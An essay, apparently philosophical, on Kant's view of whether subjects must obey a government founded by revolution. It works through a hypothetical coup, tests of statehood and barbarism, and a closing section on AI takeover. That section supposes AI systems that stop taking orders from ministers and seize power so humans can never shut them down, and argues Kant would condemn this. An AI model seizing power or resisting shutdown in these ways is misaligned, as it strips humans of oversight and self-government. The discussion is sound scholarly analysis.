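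This is a good answer to the objection that a fact alone cannot create a right. If an irregular beginning cancelled a government's authority, hardly any government would have authority. Kant also does not hold that a fact alone creates a right, because people already have a duty to live under some public authority.

Kant does much less well at explaining why people must obey this particular ruler. The decisive step in his argument depends on the condition that a people is "united by laws under a sovereign power". Bouterwek had asked about somebody who merely set himself up as master. Kant does not say how to tell whether the people under such a man are united by laws or only afraid of him.

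The same difficulty affects Kant's remark that the existing power "is already in possession of the power of Legislation". If this means the ability to give orders and have them carried out, a usurper has it, but so does the leader of a gang of robbers. If it means the authority to make binding law, Kant has assumed what Bouterwek wanted him to prove. Kant ends by saying that no constitution can completely contradict the idea of a constitution when that idea is taken as a standard. This assumes that the usurper's rule is a constitution, even if a flawed one, when it might not be one at all.

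The four-step argument can solve part of this problem. If only one body settles disputes by public law, someone who refuses its rulings has no other public authority to turn to, which is a reason to obey that body in particular. This reason applies only if the body really does settle disputes by law. So Kant's reply shows that neither a criminal origin nor serious defects disqualify a public authority, but not that everyone who wins a struggle for power has become one.

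### A coup over one hundred days

Premise 3 also makes the duty depend on events, which rarely begin or end at a precise moment. Suppose Anna lives in a republic with an elected president. On 1 March a group of colonels occupies the capital and announces that the constitution is no longer in force. By 30 March, day 30, the colonels hold the north and the president governs the south from a port. Anna's town lies between them, and both governments have sent her a tax demand. By 8 June, day 100, the president has fled abroad, his army has surrendered, and courts all over the country apply the colonels' new constitution.

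On day 1, premise 3 is false. The colonels hold some buildings, but officials elsewhere still carry out the president's orders, and the judge in Anna's town heard cases that morning under the old law. Anna must obey the president's government, and helping the colonels would be rebellion. On day 100, premise 3 is true if the colonels' courts apply law. Anna must then pay her taxes to the colonels and may not hide the president's agents in her barn.

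Anna's duty on day 30 is harder to determine. One possible answer is that her duty to the president lasts until another authority has fully replaced him. The colonels' partial control would then create no duty to obey them, but Anna may be bound to a government whose courts she can no longer reach. Another possible answer is that she must obey whichever side runs the court in her town, although her duty would then change each time the town changed hands.

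A third answer is that Anna owes obedience to neither the president nor the colonels. Beck says that on Kant's view a revolution produces an interregnum equivalent to the state of nature, and Kant's own remarks about divided states and warring factions support this reading. None of these remarks deals with a subject caught between two governments, so they are not conclusive. If this answer is right, Anna's duty to the president lapses before any duty to the colonels begins. She must still be willing to return to a single public authority, but that duty does not determine which side she should join. Kant allows anyone in the state of nature to force others into a civil condition (6:312), so the president and the colonels could both claim to be doing that.

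Somewhere between day 30 and day 100 the colonels become the government, because people use their courts, pay them taxes and stop expecting the president to return. The passage of time alone cannot make them the government, if Kant's remark about long-continued wrong applies here too. But relying on people's behavior creates a problem for the argument. If most officials and taxpayers in the contested towns treat the colonels as the government in April, the colonels will probably have won by May. Premise 3 would then be true partly because people acted as if it already were.

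The argument therefore establishes a duty to obey for those who come later, once it is settled who holds power, but not for the first people to obey. By Kant's own standards, some of those first people may have been helping a rebellion. While the outcome is still open, Anna can withhold her taxes from the colonels without substituting her private judgement for law.

### Who decides that a revolution has succeeded?

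The colonels will say on day 1 that they have succeeded, and the president may still deny it on day 1,000. Each is judging their own case, which is the problem Kant saw in a people's claim to judge its sovereign, and here too there is no higher judge to settle the dispute.

If Anna decides for herself, she seems to bring back the private judgement that Kant wanted to exclude, but the problem is limited. Under any theory of authority, people who defer to a court must first work out which body is the court. Anna can ask whose rulings the bailiffs enforce and which office registers the sale of a field. Kant forbids her to act on her view of whether the colonels deserve to rule, but that is a separate question. By day 100, she and a neighbour who supports the colonels would probably give the same answers to the factual questions. On day 60 they might disagree, and Kant gives them no way to settle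 the disagreement.

Kant's account of the French Revolution suggests how difficult it can be to date a change of sovereign. Kant held that a monarch who lets deputies represent the people has handed sovereignty back to the people. Beck dates this to 5 May 1789, when the Estates General opened at Versailles. He finds a "sophistic legalism" in the theory, and as far as he can tell, the idea that the king's act was unconstitutional in so radical a sense was Kant's own. If it was, a subject deciding that evening whom to obey could hardly have reached Kant's answer.

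Courts have sometimes considered this question. Gunmen stormed Fiji's parliament in May 2000, and the army then declared the constitution revoked and installed an interim government. In March 2001, the country's Court of Appeal ruled that the constitution was still in force. The judges found that the new order had not taken effect, because the ousted government was ready to return and the people had not overwhelmingly accepted the change. Acceptance mattered here as evidence of whether the new order had replaced the old one, which doesn't imply that a government gets its authority from consent.

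A Kantian could object that the judges held office under the constitution whose survival was in dispute. If they had found that the coup had succeeded, they would have cast doubt on their own standing to make that finding. But the interim government had promised to abide by the ruling and did accept it, so people in Fiji got a public answer and did not each have to rely on their own judgment.

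## Does any power that wins count as a state?

Suppose that by day 100 the colonels hold the whole country but have not set up any courts. Their soldiers take what they like. An officer gives Anna's strip of land to Bernd on Monday because the two men went to school together, and returns it to Anna on Friday after they quarrel. The colonels undoubtedly hold supreme power, but Kant's reply to Bouterwek does not tell Anna whether she must obey them, because it assumes that the people under a usurper are united by laws, and these people seem only to be afraid.

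Some interpreters think Kant requires only effective supreme power, so Anna must obey. Others think only a power that maintains a civil condition is a state, in which case she has no duty to obey the colonels. The philosopher Kenneth Westphal argues that Kant had two separate grounds for obedience, and that the one that applies to imperfect states is conditional.

### The case for effective power

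*Kant on Political Obligations* (Varden 2025) traces the legal positivist reading of Kant to Mary Gregor's *Laws of Freedom* (1963). Legal positivists hold that whether a rule is law depends on who made it and how, not on whether it is just. Interpreters who place Kant in this tradition, close to Hobbes, point out that he makes rights depend on the state and denies that anyone may overthrow it.

Jeremy Waldron gave the reading its best-known argument in a 1996 article, "Kant's Legal Positivism". People who sincerely want to be just still disagree about what justice requires. If they all obeyed only the laws they thought just, they would be back where Anna and Bernd were with the fence. So they need to be able to recognise the law without first agreeing that it is just. Wonicki says his own position is similar to Waldron's, and adds that on Kant's view even a very unfair government gives people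 more stability than the state of nature.

Waldron's argument gives a good reason to obey unjust laws, but it does not show that a power without laws is a state. Anna cannot recognise any law in what the officer does with her strip, because he follows no rule from one day to the next. Anyone who says she must obey him anyway needs the harsher view that Brum Torres attributes to Kant, on which uncontested power is enough.

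The best textual evidence for the harsher view is Kant's statement in the *Doctrine of Right* that subjects must bear even "what is held to be an unbearable abuse of supreme authority" (6:320). His reason is that resistance to the highest legislation can only count as abolishing the whole legal constitution. *Theory and Practice* similarly maintains the ban on resistance even if the head of state has authorised the government to act "quite violently (tyrannically)" (8:300). So Kant had tyranny in mind and made no exception for it.

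Someone who wants to limit the duty can reply that both sentences concern the abuse of an existing authority, not what it takes for one to exist. Kant also writes of abuse that people *hold* to be unbearable, so he may have been thinking mainly of subjects who exaggerate their grievances. This reply is sound, but it shows only that the two sentences don't settle whether abuse could become bad enough to end an authority. Kant doesn't suggest in either passage that it could, and if he believed so, these were the obvious places to mention it.

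A footnote in *Perpetual Peace* is more balanced. Kant says that a constitution that conforms only slightly to right is better than none (8:373). This favours obedience to very bad governments, but it also suggests that a government must conform to right at least slightly, and the colonels' soldiers may not do even that.

### Freedom, law and force

Kant came closest to saying what falls short of a state in *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), a book based on lectures that he had given for decades. He calls freedom and law the two pivots on which civil legislation turns, and adds that force has to give them effect. He then lists four ways of combining these elements (7:330–331). Applied to the strip of land, they look like this:

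| Condition | Freedom | Law | Force | What happens to the strip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anarchy | Yes | Yes | No | Anna and Bernd accept a common rule, but nobody can make the loser comply. |
| Despotism | No | Yes | Yes | A court enforces a fixed rule that the ruler imposed without treating his subjects as free. |
| Barbarism | No | No | Yes | An officer gives the strip to whomever he likes. |
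| Republic | Yes | Yes | Yes | A court enforces a public law that Anna and Bernd could both accept as free and equal citizens. |

The German word for the third element is *Gewalt*, which can mean force, power or violence. Varden, in *Kant's Four Political Conditions*, prefers "violence" because Kant gives the Latin *violentia* for it in the *Doctrine of Right* (6:307). She worries that the more neutral "force" makes it too easy to treat despotism as an ordinary civil condition, which would apparently oblige people to obey despots. But the choice of word cannot settle whether despotism is an ordinary civil condition, because Kant lists *Gewalt* as an element of the republic too. Varden has to explain that in an ideal republic the violence remains a general threat that nobody has to carry out.

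Kant adds that only the republic deserves to be called a true civil constitution. By "republic" he means only a state as such, not a democracy (7:331). Read strictly, this implies that a despotism is not a state at all, but Kant may instead be naming a standard that every state ought to meet, in which case a despotism is a state that falls short of it.

The looser interpretation fits his other works better. In *Theory and Practice* he says that paternal despotism takes away all the subjects' freedom, so that they have no rights (8:291). He still calls it a constitution, though it is about as bad as a government can be.

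The passage in the *Anthropology* does not mention obedience or rebellion, so using it to limit the duty to obey goes beyond what Kant wrote there. In the Rijeka doctoral thesis *Barbari, despoti i sloboda govora* (Barbarians, Despots and Freedom of Speech), Grgić (2023) admits that most scholars have overlooked the classification and that the concept of barbarism needs elaborating before it can serve as a criterion of legitimacy.

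### Drawing the line at the republic or at barbarism

Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka set the strictest standard. According to Smajević Roljić in *Conversations with Kant*, they hold in their 2010 commentary on the *Doctrine of Right* that people may rebel against any government that is not republican, because Kant wrote that the constitution of every state should be republican (8:350). They could also cite a passage Beck quotes, in which Kant says that people have only provisional right under any other constitution (6:341).

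On their view, very few governments of Kant's time would have had a claim to obedience. Smajević Roljić agrees with Maliks's objection that the view contradicts Kant's instruction to obey even an imperfect ruler. The view also makes the duty to obey a government founded by revolution mostly pointless, since Kant asks only for a new constitution and does not say that it must be republican. And saying that every state *should* be republican makes sense only if some states are not.

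Arthur Ripstein draws the line lower, between despotism and barbarism, in the last chapter of *Force and Freedom* (2009). Bertram (2010) summarises the distinction in *Ripstein, Kant and barbarism*. A despotic state may be unjust and oppressive, but it usually protects everyone's property and personal security. Its subjects may petition the ruler but must otherwise comply. Under barbarism, gangsters exercise arbitrary power through the machinery of the state, so there is no sovereign. People may then rise up, because they have a duty to bring those around them into a rightful condition.

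Ripstein sets aside how the rulers took power, saying that a rightful condition cannot depend on the justice of its founders any more than on the prudence of its current rulers. He can therefore accept everything Kant says about the officer in Lyon, whose Republic had courts and published laws, and still deny that Anna owes the colonels anything.

Grgić defines barbarism as a monopoly of force over a territory that prevents the rule of law by abolishing the essential elements of private and public right. These include private property, the capacity to make contracts, and family law. A despotism is gravely defective but keeps a minimum of these elements.

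Ripstein and Grgić justify resistance to barbarism differently. According to Bertram, Ripstein thinks people may rise up under the same authority that lets Anna force Bernd out of the state of nature. Grgić denies that there can strictly be a *right* to resist, because Kant thinks rights presuppose a legitimate state. He argues instead that resistance is morally permissible because the rulers are only private persons who falsely claim to be a government. The practical result is much the same, but Grgić's version is consistent with Kant's claim that there is no right to rebel.

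Maliks himself holds, in *Kant, the State, and Revolution* (2013), that nobody may resist or overthrow a Kantian state, but that very tyrannical regimes are not states and people must not obey them. The word "must" makes this stronger than what Ripstein and Grgić say about barbarism. On this view, if the colonels' regime is not a state, Anna does wrong by carrying out its orders, even if refusing would be dangerous.

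### Barbarism with statutes

Ripstein's clearest example of barbarism is Nazi Germany. He says its violations of human rights were so fundamental that they undermined the organisation that committed them. Yet the Nazi government never formally repealed the Weimar constitution, and it used a statute to strip German Jews of their citizenship in 1935. It had law and force without freedom, which is Kant's definition of despotism. If despotism is a state that subjects must obey, the distinction between barbarism and despotism seems to fail in the case where people most want it to hold.

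The best answer is that the people whom those statutes excluded did not live under law in Kant's sense. For him, public law is the means by which people hold rights against one another, and a decree that somebody has no rights does not give that person a law to live under. Kant's list of possible relations of right supports this answer. He leaves the place for a relation to beings with duties but no rights empty, because these would be "human beings without personality", serfs or slaves (6:241). A regime that treats people this way has no relation of right with them, however many statutes it publishes. Varden's *Kant and Arendt on Barbaric and Totalitarian Evil* likewise describes barbarism as using legal and political institutions to deny people what Hannah Arendt called the right to have rights.

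But this answer implies that one regime can be a state for some people and barbaric for others, which is Bertram's main objection to Ripstein. Bertram asks whether enslaved people in the United States before the Civil War may rise up, and whether a white citizen of New York may join them or must obey the imperfect government that protects his own property. He also doubts that the distinction between a state and a barbaric regime gives an answer for someone living in Madrid around 1950, under Franco's dictatorship. Jon Mandle replied in the discussion below Bertram's post that a slaveholding society certainly counts as barbaric, and that the distinction identifies which considerations matter without providing a formula. His reply is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the New Yorker may join the uprising.

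Varden accepts that the answer can differ within a single country. She suggests that when we describe actual societies, we stop dividing them into the state of nature and civil society and look for pockets of anarchy, despotism or barbarism inside them. Frederick Douglass broke the law when he escaped from slavery in Maryland, and she thinks it makes no sense to call that revolution. She argues that people who have to use violence or deception to protect themselves in such a pocket do not wrong their attackers, but still do wrong in the highest degree because they cannot treat the attackers with dignity. Kant uses that phrase for the wrong people do by staying in a lawless condition (6:307–308). Varden counts having to do this wrong as a further burden that oppression places on its victims.

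Varden's pockets describe the United States of 1850 better than a single verdict on the whole country. They fit Kant's theory less well, because his argument against resistance treats subjects as one people under one sovereign. If part of the population has no duty to obey, the sovereign's authority over the rest no longer comes from a will that includes everyone the sovereign claims to bind. The New Yorker's position is also unclear on Varden's account, because his contracts and taxes belong to a rightful condition, while a law that orders him to help catch a fugitive belongs to a barbaric one.

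### Refusing an order and resisting a ruler

The New Yorker may be able to refuse without the concept of barbarism, because Kant commands obedience to the authority that has power over you except in whatever conflicts with inner morality (6:371). He gives no example there, but he had made the same point in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793): if human beings command something evil in itself, "we may not, and ought not, obey them" (6:99–100).

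Beck thinks the passage in *Religion* justifies only passive disobedience, which means refusing an order and accepting the consequences, and only when the order is to do something evil in itself. His example is the honest man in the *Critique of Practical Reason* whom Henry VIII's supporters want as a false witness against Anne Boleyn (5:155–156). They offer him gifts and rank, then threaten his livelihood and finally his life. He still refuses, but he doesn't take up arms against the king. Beck says that a subject under a tyrant may expose abuses, propose reforms, refuse to do wrong and suffer martyrdom if necessary, but may not kill the tyrant even to save millions.

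Kant still expected subjects to obey orders they merely thought mistaken. In his 1784 essay *What Is Enlightenment?*, he says it would be ruinous if an officer on duty argued about whether an order was useful or appropriate (8:37). The officer may publish his criticism later, as a scholar addressing the public. So a tax collector under the colonels has to collect a new tax even if he thinks it foolish, but he has to refuse if they order him to forge evidence against a neighbour.

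In *Kant and the Limits of Civil Obedience*, Wit (1999) argues that for Kant people have both a moral and an enforceable obligation to obey the law. This helps explain why the command to obey has an exception for morality, since a duty that is itself partly moral could hardly require someone to bear false witness.

The exception also means that Kant's duty of obedience did not cover what Adolf Eichmann did, though Eichmann appealed to Kant's moral philosophy at his trial in Jerusalem. He organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, and deporting people to their deaths is evil in itself.

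However, the exception helps officials much more than it helps victims. A clerk ordered to draw up a deportation list may refuse, because the order requires him to wrong somebody else. A woman on the list is ordered to report to the station, which is not evil in itself. Kant does think people have a duty not to make themselves a mere means for others (6:236), so perhaps she may refuse too. But the exception does not let her fight the men who come to fetch her. She may do that only if they do not represent a state.

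Kant goes further in Reflexion 8051, an unpublished note that Beck quotes, where he writes that the people cannot rebel *except* in cases that can never arise in a civil union. His examples are the enforcement of a religion, compulsion to unnatural sins, and assassination, and he ends the list with "etc." Beck remarks that, given notes like this one, the total ban on rebellion in *Theory and Practice* might almost have surprised Kant himself.

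Smajević Roljić uses the note to argue that Kant would have allowed revolt against a government that silences its critics and imposes immoral demands. The wording does support a limit on obedience, because it places certain acts outside the civil union. A ruler who orders assassinations would then be acting outside the relationship that gives him his authority.

But the note is weak evidence, because Kant never published it and the ban he did publish contains no such exception. The note's examples would also remove the duty to obey many governments of his day, since enforcing a religion was ordinary policy in much of Europe. The note shows that Kant once thought a limit was compatible with his principles, but he may no longer have thought so in 1797.

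### Erhard, Heydenreich and the question of who decides

Erhard and Heydenreich argued for a similar limit in the 1790s. Erhard, a physician, published a book on the people's right to a revolution in 1795, and Heydenreich taught philosophy in Leipzig. On their view, a state exists to secure people's rights. A tyrant who attacks those rights destroys the state, so the people who fight him are not rebelling against any authority.

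This is a better argument than Achenwall's, which allowed subjects to break their duty to a ruler once obeying him became too dangerous. Erhard and Heydenreich do not ask anyone to break a duty. They also avoid Kant's objection that a constitution cannot permit its own overthrow, because they say the constitution no longer exists.

Kant's 1793 ban on rebellion already applied when subjects believed their ruler had forfeited the right to make laws. Forfeiture is not quite the same as dissolution, because the state survives it and needs a new ruler. But Kant's question about who decides applies to both. The ruler will deny that he has dissolved the state, and there is no judge above him and his subjects. If the subjects' opinion decides, the ban stops nobody, since any rebel can declare that the state no longer exists.

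Wonicki makes the same complaint about Byrd and Hruschka. He says they do not clearly explain how citizens should judge whether a state deserves obedience, or how letting them judge this fits with Kant's theory of authority. If citizens may decide for themselves whether a policy is just, the state's authority is always open to challenge.

Maliks answers that people have a moral responsibility to judge the moral standing of the regime as a whole, not the morality of each law. If Anna thinks a court's ruling on the stream is unjust, she may not disobey it for that reason. She has to judge whether the body that issued the ruling belongs to a state at all. If it does, its judgment replaces hers in every ordinary dispute. Maliks argues that this is compatible with Kantian authority, and he seems to be right about this, because someone who has not yet identified an authority cannot rely on it to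 do the identifying.

Kant also needs subjects to make this kind of judgment when they work out whether a revolution has succeeded. If they can recognise that a state has begun, it is hard to see why they could never recognise that one has ended.

Still, the two judgments differ in difficulty. Whether the colonels have won is mostly a question of fact, but people who disagree about morality will disagree about whether a regime meets Maliks's morally demanding definition of the state. A Catholic who thinks that any state without an established church is illegitimate could use Maliks's own words to justify a rebellion. The second reading therefore does bring back private judgment, and how much depends on what people have to judge.

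The danger is smaller if the conditions concern institutions that a regime's supporters and opponents would describe in the same way. The fairness of the colonels' land policy is a matter of opinion, but Anna can go to the courthouse and find out whether a farmer from the hill country can bring a case there.

### Westphal's two grounds of obedience

On Westphal's reading, Kant's metaphysical principles of law create a duty to obey only legitimate law, and law is legitimate only if it is compatible with the categorical imperative. Very few actual governments fully meet that standard. Westphal calls Kant's reason for obeying the others moral-pragmatic. Living in a state helps people improve their characters because it counterbalances their immoral inclinations.

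The duty to obey an actual state therefore depends on the state having this effect. Westphal explains Kant's absolute language by saying that Kant thought existing states easily met this condition. A government that pays people to inform on their neighbours and rewards its cruellest guards would presumably fail to meet it, since its subjects would probably become worse people by obeying it.

Kant does accept the psychological claim that this reading depends on. In a note to *Perpetual Peace*, he says that people develop a respect for right much more easily when a government restrains lawless inclinations (8:375–376). But he does not present this as the reason subjects must obey. His argument for the state is meant to hold even for people who are already well disposed, whose characters need less help. Wonicki also points out that Kant's state exists to protect external freedom, not to promote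 moral development as it does for Plato and Aristotle.

Westphal's reading explains why Kant could set a high standard for law and still demand obedience to governments that fell far below it. On this reading, the duty to obey depends on a claim about human psychology. That claim might be false of a particular regime or subject, so the duty is much less secure than Kant presents it as being.

### A test of statehood

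The dispute suggests four conditions that Anna could check without deciding whether the colonels deserve to rule. These conditions apply to any regime, whoever or whatever established it.

1. **Public general laws.** The regime publishes rules that cover kinds of cases, and its own officials follow them. Every version of the civil-condition reading requires this. Waldron's argument also needs laws that people can recognise, but the view that uncontested power is enough does not.
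2. **Courts.** Somebody applies the laws to disputes, and the regime enforces the rulings. The civil-condition reading requires courts because the lack of a competent judge is what makes a state of nature lawless (6:312). If supreme power is enough, the ruler's own word can end a dispute.
3. **Legal personality for everyone.** Each human being under the regime's power can hold rights that its courts must recognise, such as owning property, making contracts and suing. Ripstein's requirement that a state protect everyone implies this condition, and so does Grgić's category of discriminatory barbarism. For Varden, a failure here removes the obligation of the people whom the law excludes but not necessarily everyone else's. The effective-power reading does not require it.
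4. **An order open to reform.** Subjects can criticise the laws, and the laws can change without violence. Defenders of the civil-condition reading disagree about this one. Smajević Roljić treats it as essential, because Kant offers reform as the alternative to revolution. Grgić argues that the presence or absence of free speech neither makes a regime legitimate nor stops it from being so. Byrd and Hruschka ask for more, since they require a republic already. On the effective-power reading, a ruler ought to allow reform, but his subjects must obey him even if he does not.

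On Westphal's reading, a regime has full authority only if its laws are legitimate by the standard of the categorical imperative, so it could meet these four conditions and still lack full authority. His moral-pragmatic ground requires only that living under the regime helps people to restrain their worse inclinations, and a government might do this without meeting all four.

The colonels whose officer hands the strip back and forth fail the first two conditions, so only someone who thinks winning is enough would tell Anna to obey them. If they instead publish a land law and open courts to everyone except the hill farmers, they meet the first two conditions but fail the third. Ripstein's distinction then gives a clear answer for the farmers, who cannot sue, but not for Anna, who can.

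## Would an AI takeover be a revolution, a conquest or a transfer of power?

The colonels who overthrew Anna's president were citizens of the country they seized. Kant's paragraph on successful revolution assumes a case like this, since it concerns people's duties after subjects have overthrown their own government. An AI might not be a subject of any government. If it isn't, its seizure of power may not be a revolution, and Kant's paragraph alone would not show that humans must obey the new regime.

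### Four ways to lose power

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "AI takeover" only for cases in which AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity by doing so. He sets aside a group of humans who use AI to seize power for themselves, and a world that AI has made too complex for humans to shape. Among the things that could help AI systems gain power, he lists humans voluntarily handing it to them. This suggests four cases to consider in Anna's republic:

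1. AI systems seize power by force. The systems that run the country's defences stop taking orders from ministers and start giving orders themselves.
2. Humans seize power with AI. The colonels come back, and machines do the work of their soldiers.
3. Institutions drift. Over twenty years, ministries leave taxes, policing and budgets to AI systems, until ministers sign decisions that they can neither assess nor reverse.
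4. The people hand over power on purpose. They vote to let an AI system make their laws.

In the second case the colonels gain decisive power, so it is not strictly an AI takeover, but it could become one if the machines stopped obeying them.

Bales also distinguishes three kinds of loss. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people can no longer get food and shelter, form relationships or build a good life. In disenfranchisement, humans lose their influence over the direction of civilisation. Domination is closest to Kant's concern, because it takes away external freedom. Incapacitation is partly a matter of welfare, and Kant refuses to base Right on welfare. A people could be disenfranchised while its members lived comfortably.

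An AI can grow powerful without taking power from humans, just as someone who discovers a cure for cancer gains wealth and leaves other people more capable than before. Bales thinks AI systems would have reason to control humans only if they could overpower humans and still had something to gain from human labour or to fear from human resistance. Far more capable systems might ignore humans or take the resources humans live on. The question of obedience arises only if the AI governs, because an AI that stripped the farmland but gave no orders would not have founded a regime to obey.

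### Can an AI be a rebel?

A coup by colonels using AI is the easy case. The colonels are subjects, and they put their own judgment in place of public law whether they use rifles or drones. If they win and set up a new constitution, Kant's paragraph on obeying a regime founded by revolution applies to their regime as it did to the French one.

But machines could make it harder to tell whether the colonels have become the government. In the original coup, they became the government partly because people used their courts and paid their taxes. A commenter in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that the powerful began to treat ordinary people well only when firearms made mass armies worth having, and that AI weapons will end this. Kulveit replies that modern armies could already put down much larger unrest than they face, and that economic power and culture help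 restrain them. Even if he is right about today's armies, colonels with obedient machines could control a country where nobody cooperated with them. They would then have supreme power without the popular acceptance that the Fijian judges looked for.

AI systems that seize power for themselves are less clearly rebels. A rebel must already be bound by the law, and legal systems today generally treat AI systems as things that people own. Kant discusses a similar idea when he asks why a state may send its subjects to war. A jurist might argue that subjects are largely the ruler's product, because there would be far fewer of them without a government, so the ruler may lead them to battle as if to a hunt. Kant accepts this reasoning for potatoes and farm animals, which people may use up because they raised them. He rejects it for citizens, who share in making the law and are ends in themselves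 (6:344–346).

If AI systems are things rather than persons, an AI that brings down a government is no more a rebel than a dam that bursts and destroys the parliament. Its makers may be to blame, but nobody has put private judgment in place of law.

Suppose instead that some AI systems are persons in Kant's sense. A law that gave them only duties would put them in a category that Kant left empty in his list of relations of right, that of beings with duties but no rights. By Ripstein's and Grgić's reasoning about barbarism, they would be living under force and would owe the state no obedience. Their uprising would not be a rebellion either. However, escaping from bondage would not give them a title to govern their former owners.

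Some writers want to give AI systems legal standing to prevent violence. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades that benefit both, which would give each side a reason to keep the peace. Guive likewise argues in *The case for AI property rights* that property rights would change the probability of a violent robot revolution even if the AIs' goals stayed the same.

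Under Kant's theory, if AI systems are persons, legal standing would make them subjects, and the ban on revolution would then apply to them. They would resemble the people Kant denied the vote but still expected to obey. An AI with this standing that overthrew the government would be a revolutionary in the full sense, so Kant's paragraph would cover the regime it set up, if that regime could count as a government.

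### What a conqueror may not do

An AI that defeats a state from outside looks more like a foreign power. The comparison is imperfect because Kant's rules of war are for states, and he says that peoples without public law form tribes, not states (6:343). AI systems running in data centres across many countries have no territory or constitution of their own. But if a recognised state may not do something to a defeated people, it would be strange if a power with less standing were allowed to.

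Kant rules out wars of punishment, extermination and subjugation (6:347). Punishment requires a superior and a subordinate, but independent states are equals. Subjugation would destroy the defeated state morally, by merging its people into the victor's or by enslaving them. A state may fight to keep what belongs to it, but not to acquire power that threatens others. An AI that seized control so that humans could never shut it down would violate this limit, even if its fear of them was reasonable.

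Kant also forbids means of war that would destroy the trust needed for a later peace, such as using assassins, poisoners and agents who spread false news. He lets a victor demand contributions from the defeated country but not plunder private individuals, because their state, not they, waged the war.

After the war, the victor sets the terms of peace, and Kant admits that it does so from power, not from any right to judge the dispute. He still holds that a conquered state and its subjects keep their civil freedom. The victor may not reduce the state to a colony or its people to bondage, and hereditary bondage is absurd because nobody can inherit guilt (6:348–349).

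Kant defines a colony as a people with its own constitution, legislation and territory over which another state holds supreme executive power, as Britain did over Ireland at the time. Suppose a victorious AI let Anna's country keep its parliament and its borders and took over only the executive. This would make the country a colony, which Kant says a conqueror may not do, even though many people might think the outcome mild.

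The AI might reply that humans had broken every agreement they made with it. Kant calls a state an unjust enemy if its declared maxim would make peace impossible if everyone followed it, and his example is breaking public treaties. Other states may unite to take away its power to act this way, but they may not divide up its land or make the state disappear, because its people keep their original right to form a commonwealth (6:349–350). In the German text, the victors may make the people accept a constitution less inclined to war, though Hastie's translation presents this as the people's own right. Even if the AI could impose such a constitution, the humans would still have a state of their own.

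Humans could use Kant's rules too. In the *Doctrine of Right* he says that in a state of nature, a neighbour's growing power can justify an attack before the neighbour has done anything (6:346). But *Perpetual Peace* had rejected that maxim (8:384), so the later passage would be a weak basis for attacking an AI merely because it was becoming powerful.

### Forcing others into a civil condition

An AI could make a better argument from Kant's theory of property. Suppose AI systems are persons and share no public law with humans. Both depend on the same land, electricity and water, so they can't avoid affecting one another. They are then in a state of nature, and Kant says that anyone with a claim to external things may compel those who dispute it to enter a civil constitution (6:256, 6:312). The AI could argue that it is entitled to use force because humans refuse to live with it under a common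 law and it has the power to bring one about.

The AI could argue this without being in danger, since Capps and Rivers emphasise that Kant treats the need for a civil condition as a postulate of practical reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the innate right to freedom and the duty to enter a civil condition to every rational being, which would include a rational AI.

Kant derives the permission to force others into a civil condition from the premise that a single will cannot be a law for everyone. Anna may force Bernd to go to court with her, but she may not appoint herself the judge. Likewise, an AI could at most require humans to join it under laws that come from a will that includes both. It could not create a civil condition by imposing its own decisions on them as law. Humans could equally require the AI to submit to a common law.

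Outnumbering humans, which Bales thinks AI systems might come to do, would not help the AI either. Kant says that even if everyone else wanted a person to give up what he provisionally holds, their will would still be one-sided (6:257). The same would be true of the will of a billion AI systems that agreed among themselves.

Humans also live in states already. Kant thinks that states, too, must leave the lawless condition between them, but he proposes a federation that has no sovereign and that members may leave (6:344, 6:351). If a powerful AI stands to human states roughly as one state stands to another, it may ask them for a treaty but not for submission. Kant had already denied in *Perpetual Peace* that anyone could have a right to settle what is right by one-sided force.

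Kant's remarks on colonisation come even closer to the AI's argument. He holds that travellers may visit anywhere and offer to trade, but may not settle on another people's land without a contract. The contract must not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance when they are herders or hunters who need large areas of land, as he says of the Khoikhoi (whom he calls Hottentots), the Tungus and most American Indians. Defenders of conquest said that it civilised these peoples. They could add that the whole earth would still be lawless if everyone had been too scrupulous to found a state by force. Kant answers that good purposes do not remove the injustice of the means. He compares the argument to that of revolutionaries who want to be "unjust once and for all" so that justice can flourish afterwards (6:353).

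An AI that took power by force to give humanity better laws would be making the same argument. Kant's rule about ignorance would also apply to its contracts. If the AI understood an agreement far better than the humans who signed it, their signatures might not count for much.

Kleingeld argues in *Kant's Second Thoughts on Colonialism* that Kant endorsed European colonialism until the early 1790s, and that his belief in a racial hierarchy was crucial to his justification of it. An AI that justified its rule by its superior abilities would be closer to the position Kant gave up than to the one he published in 1797.

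Kant allows force to bring people under law (6:312) but forbids settlers to use it against peoples who have no state (6:353). The likeliest explanation is that the settlers could have stayed away. Kant says newcomers may settle without asking if they live so far off that neither side restricts the other. Bales imagines humans keeping the Earth while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. He counts this as a kind of disenfranchisement, but under Kant's rule for distant settlers it might wrong nobody.

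Unlike the European settlers, an AI in a data centre was made by humans and has nowhere else to go. This gives it a stronger claim than the settlers had to live under a law shared with humans, but not to write that law alone.

### How a king lost his power over a debt

The closest parallel in Kant to institutional drift, which involves neither a rebel nor a conqueror, is his account of 1789 (6:341–342). He says that Louis XVI, a powerful ruler, made a serious mistake when he tried to escape huge public debts by leaving the people to take on the burden and distribute it as they saw fit. This gave them lawmaking power over taxes and also over the government as a whole, because they had to be able to prevent new debts from extravagance or war. On Kant's account, the king's sovereignty disappeared rather than being suspended while the people dealt with the debt, and any implied promise to give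 it back would have been void.

Kant distinguishes changing a constitution, which he calls metamorphosis, from destroying it and starting again, which he calls palingenesis (6:340). Maliks classes the events of 1789 as metamorphosis and the uprising of 1792 as palingenesis. He also quotes a note in which Kant says that once the king had let all the people's deputies assemble, "then he was nothing". The king had made laws only as the people's representative, and now they had other representatives.

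Kant's history is doubtful. Maliks points out that Louis summoned the Estates General, not the people. The commoners were one of its three orders, and the nobles and clergy could outvote them. In his letter, the king asked only for advice and assistance, and in the standard account rebellious deputies then forced him to give up power. Maliks suggests that Kant may have had in mind the royal session of 23 June, where the king promised not to borrow without the Estates' consent but insisted that none of their decisions could become law without his. That would have been an attempt to divide sovereignty, which Kant thought impossible. The dates fit this explanation poorly, because the commoners had declared themselves the National Assembly six days earlier.

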